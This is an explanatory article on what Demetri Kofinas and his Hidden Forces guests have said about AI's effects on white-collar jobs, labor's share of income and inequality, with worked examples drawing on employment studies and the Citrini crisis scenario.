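# Demetri Kofinas on AI, Jobs and Inequality

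## Who is Demetri Kofinas, and how can we know what he thinks about AI and work?

Demetri Kofinas is a financial analyst and media entrepreneur who produces and hosts *Hidden Forces*, a weekly interview podcast about markets, geopolitics and technology. Most episodes are long conversations with a single guest, who may be an economist, investor or journalist, or occasionally a philosopher or designer. By the end of November 2026 the show had reached episode 510. In several of that year's episodes, Kofinas and his guests discussed whether artificial intelligence will take over office workers' jobs, who will collect the profits if it does, and how the people who lose out will respond.

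Kofinas's background is in business and broadcasting. According to *Demetri Kofinas*, a biography on the website of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), he graduated from New York University in 2004, worked briefly in financial services and then co-founded a company that developed software for video-game consoles. In 2008 he moved into product development for cable television. He then worked on an evening radio program, and later created and produced *Capital Account*, a television program on international finance. His degree is in economics and political science, according to Top Traders Unplugged's *Demetri Kofinas*. He also invests in young companies and has advised hedge funds and venture capital firms on new technologies, so some of his money and reputation depend on how those technologies turn out.

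Many of his listeners do too. The Hidden Forces membership page addresses investors first, then policymakers, company founders and "lifelong learners". This audience affects how the show frames its subjects. The show titled an October 2026 conversation about the AI boom and the public backlash against it "How to Hedge the AI Boom and the Unrest in France", which presents unrest as an investment risk.

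The show also covers subjects other than AI and jobs. Kofinas recorded eight episodes of *Hidden Forces* between October 14 and November 25, 2026. Going by the published notes, two were about AI and white-collar work, and the other six were about the war with Iran, young people's finances, economic populism, product design, the psychology of explanation, and a mix of market turmoil and cyber risk.

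### What is free and what is not

A typical episode runs about two hours, and only paying subscribers can hear the second hour. The free audio of Kofinas's *Who Wins and Who Loses in the AI Economy* (2026), for instance, lasts 57 minutes and 28 seconds, and the episode notes describe a further hour of conversation. Subscribers also get the transcript and, for many episodes, a written "Intelligence Report". Everyone else gets the episode notes, which introduce the guest and list the topics discussed in a few paragraphs.

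This split matters because the discussion of jobs has sometimes been in the paid second hour. In Hidden Forces' *Are We About to Enter the First White-Collar Recession?* (2025), Kofinas and the investment analyst James van Geelen left the title question for that hour. In the 2026 episodes, the main exchanges about AI and work, with John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* and the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, both come in the free first hour. Even so, if Kofinas gives no firm opinion about AI and employment in the free hours, that is only weak evidence that he hasn't given one, because he may have done so in a second hour that only subscribers have heard.

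A search for Kofinas's own words in December 2026 covered free recordings, public transcripts, his posts as @Kofinas, the show's newsletter and his appearances on other programs. It turned up one full transcript and no text from the posts or the newsletter. The transcript comes from Top Traders Unplugged (2025), an investing podcast on which he was the guest. He talks about the Federal Reserve, the lack of accountability after the financial crisis and the Iraq War, social media, and the loss of shared national stories. He mentions AI once, when he cites a news report about Meta's chatbots holding sexual conversations with children, and he does not discuss AI and jobs.

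Kofinas was also the guest in an older interview, which Hidden Forces (2021) rebroadcast in May 2021. The financial commentator Grant Williams asked him about his career and the origins of the show, but the transcript is available only to subscribers.

### Four kinds of evidence

Kofinas has said little directly about AI and work, so any account of his views has to draw on the questions he asks, the show's summaries, and his guests' claims as well as his own statements. These sources vary widely in how reliably they show what he thinks.

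When Kofinas interviewed Burn-Murdoch, they discussed, according to Hidden Forces, a question then driving much of the public debate: "What is AI going to do to the economy and our jobs?" He gave it much of an hour, which shows that he thinks it important but reveals very little about the answer he expects. Similarly, he asked his guest in the show's first episode whether we might be living in a simulation, which doesn't show that he thinks we are.

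The summaries are harder to interpret. According to the notes to the van Geelen episode, the second hour covers themes "that they identify", including a white-collar recession that could speed up the adoption of AI. "They" are van Geelen and Kofinas. Kofinas may have raised the idea himself, or van Geelen may have raised it and Kofinas asked him to go on. The notes credit Kofinas as producer and host but name no author, and they end with an appeal to subscribe. They are good evidence of what the two men discussed, but not of what either believed. Summaries are more useful when they describe something Kofinas did. In October 2026, for example, he and Williams, his co-host for that episode, challenged a guest's research on young people's finances where they thought it might be weakest.

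A guest's claims are the easiest to misattribute to Kofinas, because the press often mentions his show when reporting them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, an article for *Fortune*, reported that van Geelen had told Kofinas on his show in April 2025 that a "sword of Damocles" hung over the white-collar employee. Both the image and the forecast are van Geelen's, and the article doesn't indicate whether Kofinas agreed.

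Kofinas's own statements are the best evidence of what he thinks, but only about the subjects he was discussing. On *Top Traders Unplugged* he defined "financial nihilism", a term he popularized, as a way of investing in which people speculate on assets while treating them as "inherently or intrinsically worthless". His examples were cryptocurrencies and the shares of GameStop and of Hertz, whose stock rose after the company went bankrupt. He also said that the United States was heading toward a system of rule "to the benefit of a few over the benefit of the many". He made that second remark while arguing for public oversight of technology platforms, so applying it to AI and wages is an inference, though a natural one.

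### An interest older than ChatGPT

Kofinas was discussing AI and work before chatbots became popular. Episode 1 of his show Hidden Forces, *How will Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and Automation Impact the Future of Work?*, was a conversation with David Kirkpatrick, a technology journalist and the author of *The Facebook Effect*. Its exact date is uncertain, but INET lists another episode under August 28, 2017, and the first is very unlikely to be later than that. That puts it at least five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jobs were one of several topics, along with surveillance, cyberattacks, blockchain technology and algorithms whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

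Kofinas returned to the subject in 2021 with Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who now runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. Lee had just co-written *AI 2041*, a book that imagines the world twenty years on. Most of the free half of Hidden Forces' *A.I. Future* explained deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data that is the basis of today's AI. Kofinas and Lee left job displacement for the paid half, along with deepfakes, autonomous weapons, digital currency and what money would mean in a "post-scarcity" world, where machines produce goods so cheaply that most people can have what they need. According to the notes, Lee believes we are moving toward such a world.

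Hidden Forces later ran other interviews about AI. Its home page still features one with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher about their book *The Age of AI*. In episode 453, according to Hidden Forces, Kofinas and the economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, discussed whether AI investment had become a bubble and where the productivity gains would come. By 2026 the conversations focused more on effects on workers that were already visible, and the guests had begun to rely on a few terms from labor economics.

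### The terms, with one analyst as the example

A junior analyst at an investment firm might read company filings, update a spreadsheet, write a two-page note on whether the shares look cheap, and take calls from clients who want to argue about it. This is called knowledge work, or white-collar work, because she is paid mainly to handle information.

A technology is a *substitute* for an analyst's labor when it does her task in her place. If software reads the filings and writes the note well enough, the firm can cover the same companies with fewer analysts. It is a *complement* when it makes the rest of her work more valuable. If the software only fills in the spreadsheet, she may be able to follow thirty companies instead of ten, which makes her judgment worth more to the firm. The same program can do both, replacing one analyst and raising another's pay.

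Much of the argument about AI and jobs is over whether AI will mostly replace workers or complement them, and how soon. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) call people "alarmed" if they expect AI to substitute for human intellect across many fields and cause mass unemployment, and "patient" if they expect it to gradually displace some labor and complement the rest. On Kofinas's show, Kedrosky treated AI as a substitute.

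Counting jobs can miss part of what happens to the analyst. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that advanced AI will change the value of human expertise as well as eliminate some jobs. If the software takes over the routine spreadsheet work, fewer people can do the difficult work that remains, and those who can may earn more. If it instead takes over the judgment and leaves her to check the formatting, far more people could do her job, and her pay would probably fall even if the firm cut no jobs.

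*Agentic AI* makes substitution easier to imagine. When an ordinary chatbot answers the analyst's question about a filing, she still decides what comes next and carries the work from one step to another. Those small decisions make up a good deal of her job. An agentic system can take an instruction such as "update our view of this retailer after today's results", fetch the filing, change the spreadsheet, draft the note and check the figures, returning to her only when it has finished or got stuck.

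The *labor share* is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. Suppose a firm has ten analysts who earn $70,000 each, and it produces $1 million of value a year. Labor's share is 70%. The firm then brings in AI, keeps five analysts, raises their pay to $84,000 and produces $1.2 million. Labor's share falls to 35% (leaving aside wages at the company that makes the software). Output and the average wage have both risen, but most of the income now goes to owners, so we can't tell who gets the gains just from whether wages are rising.

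The economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled an extreme version in which, according to Fortune (2026), AI eventually handles every task that growth depends on, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero. People may still have jobs, but the analyst's pay is tied to the cost of replacing her with computing power, while the economy grows by adding more computers. The model describes the long-run outcome and doesn't predict her salary next year.

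### The 2026 episodes

Five conversations from 2026 bear most directly on AI, jobs and inequality. Besides Burn-Murdoch and Kedrosky, the guests were Will Manidis, an investor who co-founded a healthcare AI company; Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of Boston Consulting Group; and Robert Armstrong, a *Financial Times* columnist. The questions below paraphrase the episode notes. The date of the Manidis interview is an estimate based on its episode number, 479 of Kofinas's *Hidden Forces*.

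- April 13: John Burn-Murdoch. What will AI do to the economy and to jobs?
- Around May: Will Manidis. What does the concentration of AI wealth mean for labor and the social contract?
- October 22: Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak. Are younger generations really falling behind?
- October 26: Paul Kedrosky. What happens to white-collar work if AI substitutes for labor, and how dangerous is the investment boom behind it?
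- November 2: Robert Armstrong. How should investors prepare for the AI boom and the backlash against it?

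## Will AI take knowledge workers' jobs?

By late 2026, employers in several countries were hiring fewer young people into the office jobs that AI does best, though overall employment had held up. Kofinas discussed what this might mean with two guests who approached it very differently. In April he spoke with John Burn-Murdoch, the chief data reporter of the *Financial Times*, who co-writes *The AI Shift*, its weekly newsletter on AI and work. According to Hidden Forces, they discussed which jobs are most exposed to AI and why entry-level hiring has fallen, and compared AI with the cash machine, the combustion engine and the Internet. In October, Paul Kedrosky argued that AI replaces workers rather than helping them.

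### Which jobs are most exposed

Economists call a job "exposed" if a language model could do, or help with, a large share of its tasks. They rate each task in an occupation and combine the ratings into a score. A high score doesn't mean the worker is about to lose her job, because the score includes tasks that AI would speed up as well as tasks it would take over.

The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) name tellers, file clerks, bookkeepers and receptionists as relatively exposed, and they examine software developers and customer service workers separately. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff come first in a similar French ranking by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, the French central bank (Loupia, 2026, *Les femmes occupent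 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*). About 4.5 million French employees hold the most exposed jobs, and nearly 63% of them are women, compared with 49.5% of all employees.

### Hiring fell before ChatGPT

According to the notes to the Burn-Murdoch episode, entry-level hiring began to decline before large language models arrived. Such models existed by 2020, but few employers used them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If firms were already hiring fewer junior staff by then, something other than AI started the decline and may still be contributing to it.

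Two economists at Google made this case in detail in January 2026. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, analyzed more than 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Many exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They also doubt that companies could have reorganized around AI so fast, since OpenAI didn't offer a business version of ChatGPT until August 2023. (Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, though that doesn't change the dates.)

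They add that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers neither hire nor fire anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. A mid-career group stays the same size because as many workers age into it as age out.

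Iscenko and Curto Millet's evidence that firms adopted AI slowly is weaker than the rest of their case. It comes from a Census Bureau survey in which only 12% of large businesses reported using AI by the third quarter of 2025. Kedrosky has criticized the bureau's adoption questions for asking about machine-learning tools that were already old ten years ago. But better adoption figures for 2025 wouldn't explain why vacancies fell in the spring of 2022.

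The *Financial Times* was also cautious. In a July 2025 analysis described by FlowingData (2025), it found no link yet between new workers' jobs and exposure to AI. In another analysis, summarized in Techmeme's *US and UK entry-level graduate job listings have plunged since 2022*, it attributed the drop partly to economic uncertainty and offshoring and called the evidence for AI tentative.

### Cash machines, engines and the Internet

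The cash machine, or ATM, is the optimists' favorite example. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, Webb credits the economist James Bessen with showing that ATMs didn't put bank tellers out of work, though most people would expect them to.

The number of tellers equals the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each. A hypothetical bank with 100 branches and 12 tellers in each employs 1,200 tellers. ATMs take over routine withdrawals, and each branch now needs only eight tellers. If nothing else changed, 400 people would lose their jobs. But a branch with eight tellers is cheaper to run, so the bank can make money in places where it couldn't before. If it opens another 50 branches, it employs 1,200 tellers again.

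Something like this happened in the United States, according to an interview published by EconoFact (2024). Each branch had fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, so the total number of tellers didn't change much. But the same interview cites a government forecast that teller numbers will fall by roughly 20% to 25% over ten years. The extra branches had saved the tellers' jobs, and customers who can bank on a phone have less need of a branch.

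The example shows that automation can leave employment unchanged if demand grows enough, and how much growth that takes. When each branch needs a third fewer tellers, the bank must open 50% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. If AI cut the labor in a research note by 90%, clients would have to want ten times as many notes to keep employment the same. They might want more, but ten times as many seems unlikely.

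The economist Carl Benedikt Frey objects to the teller story on different grounds in *AI automation anxiety*. He expects AI to shift work from employees to customers, who will do for themselves what they used to pay others to do. For example, a lawyer loses a fee when a small business owner drafts her own contract with a chatbot, even though the chatbot hasn't automated the lawyer's job in the usual sense.

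Kofinas and Burn-Murdoch used the other two comparisons, the combustion engine and the Internet, to consider how AI resembles and differs from earlier technologies. The notes don't give their conclusions, but both comparisons have familiar interpretations. The combustion engine took over nearly all the work that horses did, and horses had no other work to move into, whereas many people went on to drive, build and repair the new vehicles. Pessimists about AI think office workers are now in the horses' position, because a machine that handles information in general could also do the new jobs that appear. The Internet suggests a slower and more mixed outcome. Over a couple of decades, it shrank some occupations, such as travel agents, and created others, such as web developers.

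### Kedrosky's case that AI replaces workers

Kedrosky regards AI as a general-purpose technology, useful across most of the economy, that substitutes for human labor. According to Hidden Forces, the implications he and Kofinas drew from this in their October episode were the scale and speed of layoffs, the "repricing" of white-collar work, and social disruption that has already begun. They also spent much of the episode on the investment boom behind AI.

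If he is right, the cash machine is a poor guide to how AI will affect office jobs. It did one task, and tellers could move to others. A technology that does most information tasks leaves an office worker with fewer others to move to, and a firm can adopt it by buying a subscription, without rebuilding a factory. Repricing means pay falls even for those who keep their jobs. If software that costs $10,000 a year can do most of the work of an analyst who earns $70,000, her employer has little reason to give her a raise and some reason to offer the next analyst less.

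Kedrosky had earlier explained why programmers might feel this first. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, a conversation recorded in December 2025 and published by the economist Paul Krugman (2025), he called language models "loose grammar engines". They learn the rules of a field from examples and predict what should come next. A small mistake in a computer program usually breaks it, so training gives the model a clear signal about what works. A small change to an English sentence gives a much weaker signal, because readers often can't say which version is better. Models improved quickly in many other fields during 2026, contrary to Kedrosky's view that progress outside software was slowing sharply, but his explanation of why they are so good at programming doesn't depend on that view.

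Employment figures fit that account. INSEE (2026), the French national statistics office, reported in March that in both the United States and France, employment in computer programming had begun to fall over the previous two years while the value the industry produced was rising. One would expect this if AI were substituting for workers, though technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and may still have been correcting for it.

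In the paid second hour, Kedrosky and Kofinas discussed why warehouses and logistics are far easier to automate than health care and the skilled trades. One likely reason is that a company can design a warehouse around its robots, with flat floors, standard boxes and a barcode on everything, whereas a nurse has to deal with whichever patient comes in. Office workers who lose their jobs might move into health care or the trades, where jobs may be safer, but it can take years to qualify.

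### AI in Kofinas's own business

Kofinas discussed the case closest to his own experience two weeks before the Kedrosky episode, with Jim Bianco, founder of the investment research firm Bianco Research. In the free first hour, according to Hidden Forces, they discussed how agentic AI has already changed the economy and their own companies, which sell financial research and continuing education.

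The notes don't describe what has changed, but AI could affect such a business in at least two ways. It could make the work cheaper, because an agent can gather a guest's papers, draft questions or turn a two-hour transcript into a written summary. It could also reduce what customers will pay. Kofinas sells transcripts and written reports along with his interviews, and a subscriber with a good AI system may decide she can produce her own briefing. The notes credit only two people with making the show, Kofinas and Stylianos Nicolaou, an editor and engineer. Because there are so few jobs to cut, AI may affect Kofinas more by competing with his products than by saving him money on staff.

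Kofinas has firsthand knowledge here that he lacks about the wider labor market, so his account would be more useful than most of the show's discussion of AI. The notes to the episodes with Burn-Murdoch, Kedrosky and Bianco don't record whether he agreed with his guests about AI and jobs.

### What US payroll records show

The most detailed test of both guests' arguments uses data from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment changed at different ages.

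Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew about 10%. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if their employment had grown as fast as in the other three groups. This is the study's headline figure, up from 15% a year earlier. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed jobs, employment rose about 10%.

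The results support Kedrosky in one respect. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly work with the model. This suggests that replacing workers is only part of what AI does.

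The evidence gives less support to his predictions about layoffs and pay. Since 2022 young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and the gap has opened because firms hire fewer newcomers. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed professions, so some repricing could be missing from the data.

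Burn-Murdoch's point about timing is sound, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came later, and the gap kept widening even after interest rates began to fall, which a temporary shock in 2022 doesn't easily explain.

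Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. Their estimates below compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Shortfall in employment growth |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
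| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (could be chance) |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but that difference is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, it could have hurt their job prospects even without AI. But language models are especially good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's real effect.

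The ADP data also call for caution because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

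Other researchers disagree about the cause. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the Census Bureau, uses government records and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Hiring dropped at once, which AI would not easily explain if Iscenko and Curto Millet are right that companies adopt it slowly. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) describes a study of 650 million hiring records from four advanced economies that ties the fall in early-career hiring more closely to remote work than to AI. That may be because juniors are harder to train remotely. But in the ADP data, adjusting for remote work removes only a small part of the gap.

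### Fewer hires, but not fewer jobs

A French study shows how easily people can misread such results. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported the shortfall as 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. The headline of Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) turned this shortfall in hiring into 75,000 permanent jobs "destroyed" by AI each year.

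A firm can hire fewer people without cutting jobs. If a firm of 100 replaces 20 departing staff one year and 12 the next, its hiring falls by 40% but it still employs 100 people. Bergeaud and colleagues found that departures from permanent jobs had fallen too, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. This is still bad news for people looking for a first job, because those who already have jobs are staying in them.

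The 19% figure from the United States needs similar care, because it compares two groups and doesn't measure their combined employment. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the ADP sample were in the more exposed jobs and 43 were in the rest. An 11% fall reduces the 57 to about 51, and 10% growth raises the 43 to about 47, for a total of 98, a loss of only 2%. If a graduate who would once have become a bookkeeper takes a job in construction instead, she lowers the first number and raises the second, which widens the gap without changing how many people are working. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

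Broader figures show little sign of mass displacement so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than a month earlier (HRD America, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei, had warned of heavy white-collar job losses, but its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact on the US labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

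Total employment could still fall later, since many firms have only begun to use AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to measure the overall effect. Employers' expectations differ. In a euro-area survey described by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster growth in their workforce. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

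## Who gets the gains from AI, and who pays?

Hedge fund manager Alap Shah expects most of the gains from AI to go to the people who own it. He also thinks the workers who lose out will cut their spending enough to hurt the whole economy. He made this case in an episode Kofinas released on June 1, 2026. According to Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, Shah considers AI a different category of technology from anything before it. The notes don't show whether Kofinas accepted Shah's argument.

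The details are in "The Global Intelligence Crisis", a series of three essays, two of them by Shah. The other, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, grew out of a question Shah had asked Citrini Research, James van Geelen's firm. Van Geelen had warned about white-collar jobs on Kofinas's show in 2025. The essay is written as a memo to investors from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini (2026) presents this as a scenario, not a prediction. Lichtenberg (2026) called it "highly speculative". Two days after the essay appeared, Flight (2026) published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, for the trading firm Citadel Securities.

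### Shah's argument, premise by premise

Shah argues that in past waves of automation, white-collar work was an "escape valve" that absorbed people who lost their jobs to machines. He says AI closes it because AI can do analysis and management too. White-collar work was probably never open to everyone, though. Autor (2024) argues that when computers automated clerical and factory jobs, decision-making power and the money that came with it went to elite experts, usually the minority of adults with degrees. The employment studies so far show weaker hiring of young people, not a collapse in office work.

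His next premise is that labor's share of income falls. Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI bill has quadrupled, but its total costs are down by $15 million. So in the scenario, companies whose sales fall buy more AI to save money and lay off more people, which reduces other companies' sales.

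Consumer spending falls sharply in the scenario because white-collar workers do so much of the spending. They make up half of US employment and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, according to the Citrini figures that the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In the scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%, after a few months in which people live on their savings. If the 2% who lost their jobs had spent as much as the average white-collar worker and then stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. For it to fall by 3% or 4%, the layoffs must hit unusually high earners or people who still have jobs must cut back out of fear, and Citrini assumes both.

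Citrini then describes how the damage could spread to the financial system. Lenders have made long-term loans assuming that software companies will keep their subscribers and well-paid homeowners will keep their salaries. If both assumptions fail, borrowers who once looked safe begin to default.

Finally, Shah describes the AI trade as a "synthetic short" on the US consumer. A short is a bet that an asset's price will fall, and a synthetic short makes the same bet by holding other assets. An investor who buys chipmakers' shares, for example, profits if companies replace staff with AI. Those staff also spend money at shops, restaurants and airlines, so if Shah's earlier premises are right, the investor has in effect bet against those businesses, perhaps without meaning to.

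Shah has deliberately made a similar bet. He told Bloomberg TV that his fund, Lotus Technology Management, generally shorts businesses it expects AI to disrupt and owns "a lot of semiconductors". After the Citrini essay came out, a fund that tracks software shares dropped 4.8%, while three big Asian chipmakers each rose more than 2.5%. Positions like his gain from both moves. He said the size of the reaction surprised him. He also co-founded LittleBird, which makes a personal AI agent. He stands to make money if investors believe the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

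### Is labor's share falling?

By one measure, the share of US income going to wages has fallen sharply. Market Monetarist's *The Forgotten Greenspan Rule* puts wages at 72.0% of US net national income in the second quarter of 2026, after the author's own adjustment for the business cycle. Between 1963 and 2019, the figure averaged 78.4% and never dropped below 75.9%. The profit share rose from 12.4% at the end of 2019 to 18.8%.

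The fall fits Shah's premise, but AI is unlikely to explain all of it. The comparison starts before the pandemic, about three years before ChatGPT was released, and the blog attributes the rise in profits to the Federal Reserve.

Part of the longer decline may also come from how statisticians count income. Noahpinion's *Roundup 86* describes work by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on "pass-through" companies, whose profits go straight onto their owners' personal tax returns. If a doctor who owns such a practice takes her earnings as profit instead of salary, statisticians count them as capital income instead of labor income, even though she does the same work for the same money. A gradual shift like this would more easily explain a drift over decades than a sudden drop after 2019.

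### What happens to spending when wages lose ground

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100, workers receive 60 in wages and owners receive 40 in profits. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40% of theirs. AI then moves 5 from wages to profits.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 60 | 55 |
| Profits | 40 | 45 |
| Workers' spending | 54 | 49.5 |
| Owners' spending | 16 | 18 |
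| Total consumption | 70 | 67.5 |

Output is the same, but consumption is down by 2.5, because each unit that moves from a worker to an owner reduces spending by half a unit. With the new split, consumption is 67.5% of output. Output must grow by about 3.7%, to 103.7, to bring consumption back to 70.

That isn't much, since an economy growing by 2% a year would grow by that much in less than two years. So a single shift of this size wouldn't cause the spiral that Citrini imagines, which requires wages to keep losing ground faster than output grows, year after year. Shah does expect rapid change, and in February he sketched a case in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months.

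The example leaves out prices, investment and government spending, and each could change the result. If AI makes goods 3.6% cheaper, 67.5 buys as much as 70 did before. If owners put the money they don't consume into new data centers, total demand needn't fall, although more of it would go to builders and chipmakers and less to restaurants. The government could also tax some of the profits and give the money to people who will spend it.

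"Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, has the same problem. Somebody receives the income from that output, and the income stops circulating only if they neither spend it nor lend it to someone who will.

### Rising shares can hide falling wages

Owners may also spend more because their shares have gone up. In October, Kofinas discussed this with Jim Bianco, who argues that capital gains and asset ownership, rather than wages, now drive consumer spending and people's sense of how the economy is doing. Hidden Forces connects this to the "K-shaped economy", in which one group's income, wealth or spending rises while another's stays flat or falls.

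Suppose that owners' shares in the invented economy rise in value by 50 and the owners spend 5% of the gain. That adds 2.5 to consumption, bringing it back to 70. The total doesn't show that workers are still buying less than before.

The arrangement also depends on share prices staying high. Bianco and Kofinas discussed how much of the US market's gains came from a small group of AI-related companies. A month later, Kofinas and Vincent Deluard, a strategist at the financial firm StoneX, discussed the "fragile link" (the notes' phrase) between high asset prices and consumer spending. This complicates Shah's picture, because rising AI shares support American consumers, or at least those who own shares. If AI shares fell, those consumers would have less to spend at a time when some workers' wages were already under pressure.

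### How much of the growth is just construction?

Paul Kedrosky worries about the AI investment itself. In his October episode, he and Kofinas discussed how much of the recent growth in US output and share prices comes from companies' AI spending on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. The notes don't include a figure.

Growth of this kind is a poor measure of whether AI has made anyone more productive. A data center adds to GDP while a company builds and equips it, even if nobody finds a profitable use for it. Imported chips add much less, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Suppose output grows from 100 to 102 in a year, and extra spending on AI accounts for half of the increase. If companies spend the same amount on AI the next year, that spending is still at a record level but adds nothing to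 growth, and the economy grows by only about 1%.

Kedrosky thinks the boom could end in a Japan-style "balance-sheet recession", a slump in which companies that have borrowed too much use their income to pay off debt instead of investing. A company might, for example, borrow $80 million to build a data center worth $100 million. If demand for computing disappoints and the building is worth only $50 million, the company owes $30 million more than it owns. It may still have customers, but it will use their payments to reduce the debt, and it won't borrow more however low interest rates go. When many companies do this at the same time, they reduce each other's sales. Japan had such a recession after its property and stock prices collapsed in the early 1990s.

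Kedrosky sees several of the ingredients in place. Credit is loose, much of the boom is a bet on data-center real estate, and the leading AI companies depend on very few customers for revenue. Governments usually respond to such a slump by borrowing and spending, but he expects them to have less and less room to do so. In the next episode, Robert Armstrong was more reassuring about one part of this. He argued that the biggest cloud companies start from a stronger position than their counterparts in the Internet boom did, because their profits can absorb losses that would ruin a company building on borrowed money.

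Kedrosky and Citrini describe almost opposite disasters. In Citrini's scenario, AI works extremely well, Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue, and the harm comes from lost wages. Kedrosky's recession begins when investors decide that the AI assets they paid for are worth less than they thought. Workers could lose their jobs either way, but owners do well for much longer in Citrini's version.

### Manoj Pradhan's contrary view

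Kofinas had heard a different view of inequality in the episode just before Shah's, from Manoj Pradhan, an economist who founded the research firm Talking Heads Macroeconomics. They mostly discussed aging populations and interest rates, but in the paid second hour they turned to what Hidden Forces calls Pradhan's "contrarian view on AI and inequality". Pradhan drew on the labor economist David Autor and on his own use of AI tools in research. He believes that AI's diffuse effect on white-collar work makes it different in kind from earlier technological revolutions.

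The notes don't include Kofinas's conclusion about inequality. Many people fear that AI will widen it, so a contrarian probably expects it to widen less, or even to narrow, but this is a guess based only on the adjective "contrarian".

Autor's published work shows how such an argument could run. The power loom threatened weavers in particular, whereas AI takes over small parts of many office jobs. Autor and Thompson think AI could also lower the barriers to well-paid fields such as law, health care and software, so that more workers with suitable training and AI tools could enter them. They warn that AI could instead widen inequality, and they expect some of both.

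Pradhan and Shah agree that AI is unlike earlier technologies. Shah thinks that because AI affects so much office work, displaced workers have no better jobs to move to. But if AI does a little of everyone's work, few people need to change jobs. Which of them is closer to the truth depends largely on whether AI continues to do only a small part of each job or comes to do most of it.

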